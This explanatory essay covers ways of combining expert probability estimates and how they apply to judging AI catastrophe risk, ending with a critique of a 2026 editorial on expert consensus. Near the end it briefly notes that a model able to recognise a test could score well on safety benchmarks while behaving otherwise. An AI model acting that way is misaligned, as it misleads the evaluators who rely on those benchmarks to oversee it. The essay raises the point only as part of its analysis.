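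The mean suits someone who thinks that one of the ten experts is right but has no idea which. For that person, there is a one in ten chance that the danger is 50 per cent, which alone adds five percentage points to the mean. The median stays the same however extreme the outlying opinions are. This limits the effect of typing errors and exaggeration, but it also limits the influence of a lone expert who knows more than the rest.

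According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the geometric mean is exactly right if the experts are all reporting the same evidence, or if they all exaggerate or understate it to the same degree. It treats the dissenter on a panel of ten as one noisy reading among the ten. The choice between the mean and the geometric mean matters even with two experts. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert says 1 per cent and the other says 10 per cent, which gives a mean of 5.5 per cent and a geometric mean of odds of 3.2 per cent.

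Forecasters sometimes push a combined probability further towards 0 or 100 per cent, which they call extremising. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that the plain average of probabilities for yes-or-no events is generally not extreme enough. If ten people each hold different evidence that an event is unlikely, their combined evidence should make it look less likely than any one of them thinks.

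The usual formula can go badly wrong with rare disasters, because it pushes estimates below 50 per cent towards zero. The two panel members in the earlier example started at 5 per cent, each saw a different worrying test result and moved to 17.4 per cent. Pooling their evidence gave 45.7 per cent. An organiser who saw only the two final estimates and doubled their log-odds would publish 4.2 per cent, because the formula doesn't account for both members having moved upwards. This is another reason for a panel to record where each member started and what moved her.

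### Weighting experts by tested performance

All three averages weight every member equally, unless the organiser adds weights. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on a test. The organiser mixes questions about the unknown quantity with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a middle figure, a low figure that she thinks the answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that she thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

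In Cooke's method, an expert's weight depends on two scores. The first measures whether the right share of true answers fell into each of her ranges. Out of 20 answers, about one should fall below her low figure, nine between her low and middle figures, nine between her middle and high figures, and one above her high figure. The second score is higher for narrower ranges, because a forecast that the sea will rise by between zero and 50 metres is safe but useless. Cooke multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to experts whose first score is too low.

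The first score can penalise overconfidence heavily. Suppose the true answers to nine of 20 questions fall outside an expert's 90 per cent ranges, four below and five above, with the other 11 split six and five between the two middle ranges. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in a thousand tests, so her first score is about 0.0009, compared with 1 for a perfect result. A famous but overconfident professor can therefore lose nearly all her influence to an unknown, better-calibrated colleague.

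Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this method with equal weights in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and precision. The gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions.

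*Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment* (2019), by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, applied the method to the melting ice that the IPCC left out of its 2007 table. It weighted the estimates of 22 experts and concluded that sea level could plausibly rise by more than two metres by 2100 if warming was strong. A panel that had to agree on its wording might have left that figure out.

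A panel on AI risk could weight its experts by their accuracy on seed questions about benchmark scores or the number of reported cyberattacks next year, which would probably improve its forecasts of such things. The case for using the same weights on estimates of extinction risk is much weaker, because nobody knows whether skill at one kind of question carries over to the other.

### Predictions about AI progress and about catastrophe

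The best evidence on that comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament, whose forecasters also answered short-range questions. By mid-2025, four of the short-range questions about AI had clear answers. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
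|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. When questions are correlated, a track record is weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, and the same is true of a vote when panel members' views are correlated.

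Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, which gives governments little reason to favor the experts, who are more optimistic about their own technology. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

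The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining estimates instead of picking a favourite expert. However, neither the individuals nor the median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and that rule can't be applied to AI catastrophes because they have no trend to extend.

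Later forecasts are harder to score. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Forecasters who expected governments to step in were arguably right about the politics, but the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the suspension didn't count because the models were already out.

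It could take centuries to find out which experts were right about a rare catastrophe, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be no survivors to reassess them. One expert might put the risk at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent. The first estimate implies a 90.4 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies 99.0 per cent. If ten such years pass, a reader who trusted the two experts equally at the start should now trust the second only about 10 per cent more than the first.

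The short-range answers don't help much either. The Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on these questions and how high they put existential risk. Cooke's method would therefore have given neither the worried nor the unworried much extra weight. This isn't too surprising, since a benchmark forecast depends mainly on how fast AI improves, while a catastrophe also depends on what the systems try to do and how people respond.

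The record does matter indirectly. Someone who wrongly expected slow progress should now give more weight to rapid progress, and LEAP's median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But the record doesn't show whether that expert's estimates for each scenario are accurate.

### Why a weak forecast can still change a decision

A minister who can't tell which experts to believe still has to decide whether, for example, to spend $15 billion on a precaution that would certainly prevent a $1,000 billion catastrophe. At the majority's risk estimate of 1 per cent, the expected damage is $10 billion and the precaution isn't worth the money. But suppose the minister gives the lone expert who said 50 per cent a weight of only 2 per cent, a fifth of her share of the panel. The combined risk is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or about 2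 per cent, and the expected damage is $19.8 billion. The precaution is now worth the money, even though the minister is still 98 per cent confident that the dissenter is wrong.

It may be cheaper to find out whether the dissenter is right. If a study could settle in time which of the two estimates is correct, the minister could buy the precaution only if the dissenter was right. In this example, the study would be worth up to $4.9 billion more than buying the precaution at once. This is a good reason for dissenters to explain what they think others have missed, since an estimate alone doesn't show what to study.

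The mean gives too much influence to whoever names the most extreme number. An expert who privately believes 10 per cent could say 50 or 99 to frighten the minister. Other averages can give an extreme estimate too little influence. In the table, nine experts stay at 1 per cent while the tenth expert's estimate changes.

| Tenth expert's estimate | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
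| 99% | 10.8% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.9% | 1% | 0.4% |

On a panel of ten, an extreme sceptic hardly moves the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half. If he says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other nine think. Any average that depends on how far a dissenter is from the others can therefore be distorted by exaggeration in at least one direction. The median is safest, because once a member's estimate is above the middle, raising it further does not change the median.

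A panel could use the median as its headline forecast and print every estimate beside it. Experts could no longer move the headline by exaggerating, and a government deciding on a precaution could still see that one of them estimated 50 per cent. The government could then weight that expert's estimate according to her reasons. She deserves more than a tenth of the total weight if she has a test result that others can repeat, and less if she has only a hunch.

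The objection is harder to answer when it concerns losses instead of probabilities, because probabilities stop at 100 per cent but someone can always describe a disaster a thousand times as bad as the last one. If the minister's trust stayed the same, whoever described the worst disaster would always persuade her. Her trust should fall when a claim grows without further evidence, because the larger claim is easier to invent and less likely to be true. If her trust falls a thousandfold when the claimed loss grows a thousandfold, the expected loss is no greater than before.

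Philosophers still argue about how steeply it should fall, and nobody can prove an answer. In practice, the most useful check is that precautions carry extreme harms and risks of their own. One expert can claim that AI might end humanity, another can claim that delaying it would forgo cures for millions of people, and the minister has to ask both for evidence. This seems enough to keep the minister from basing policy on a bare number, though it still leaves a lot to the minister's judgment.

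### Is the lack of consensus a reason for calm?

In October 2026, Bloomberg published an editorial that treated disagreement among experts as reassuring. The Korea Times ran it under the title *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. The editorial called extinction scenarios "far from an expert consensus" and cited Stanford University's AI Index, the International AI Safety Report and a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

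Experts have reached no consensus that AI is likely to cause human extinction, or that it is very unlikely to. The Safety Report's earlier editions described experts on both sides, and half of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. The lack of consensus therefore doesn't mean that experts consider the risk low.

Disagreement among experts is evidence of safety only if a real danger would probably have led them to agree by now. As an example, say there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a 1 per cent chance that experts would agree it is real if it weren't.

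| If the danger were real, the chance that experts would already agree | Probability of danger, given that they don't |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.6% |

The top row suits a danger that leaves plenty of early evidence, such as a drug that injures patients in its first trials. Loss of control looks more like the bottom row. The systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so competent experts could easily be divided even if the danger is real. In that case, their disagreement lowers the estimated risk only from 5 to 4.6 per cent.

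Researchers have also had few ways to reach a consensus. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argued that no genuine mechanism existed for forming one on AI policy. He described the Safety Report, the editorial's first source, as a synthesis of evidence that can report agreement reached elsewhere. He wrote before the UN panel began its work, and about agreement on policy rather than on the chance of extinction. Still, it is odd to treat a lack of consensus as a scientific result when hardly anyone had organised an attempt to reach one.

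The editorial's other arguments don't depend on consensus. It says that numerous technical analyses have found extinction threats "all but implausible", but it names none, so readers can't tell whether they are independent studies or versions of the same one. It also says that newer models often do better on safety benchmarks. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if a model can recognise a test, because every expert who relies on the benchmark would then be wrong at the same time.

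Its best argument is that recent incidents came from flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix. The UN panel also blamed neglected security for the OpenAI incident, but doubted that better security would be enough to control more capable agents. An attempt to contain such an agent would be better evidence of who is right than another count of experts.

The editorial says that even unlikely risks deserve to be taken seriously. It asks Congress to clarify who is liable for harm, fund more testing of high-risk models and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities in confidence. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent would probably support all of these measures and want more.
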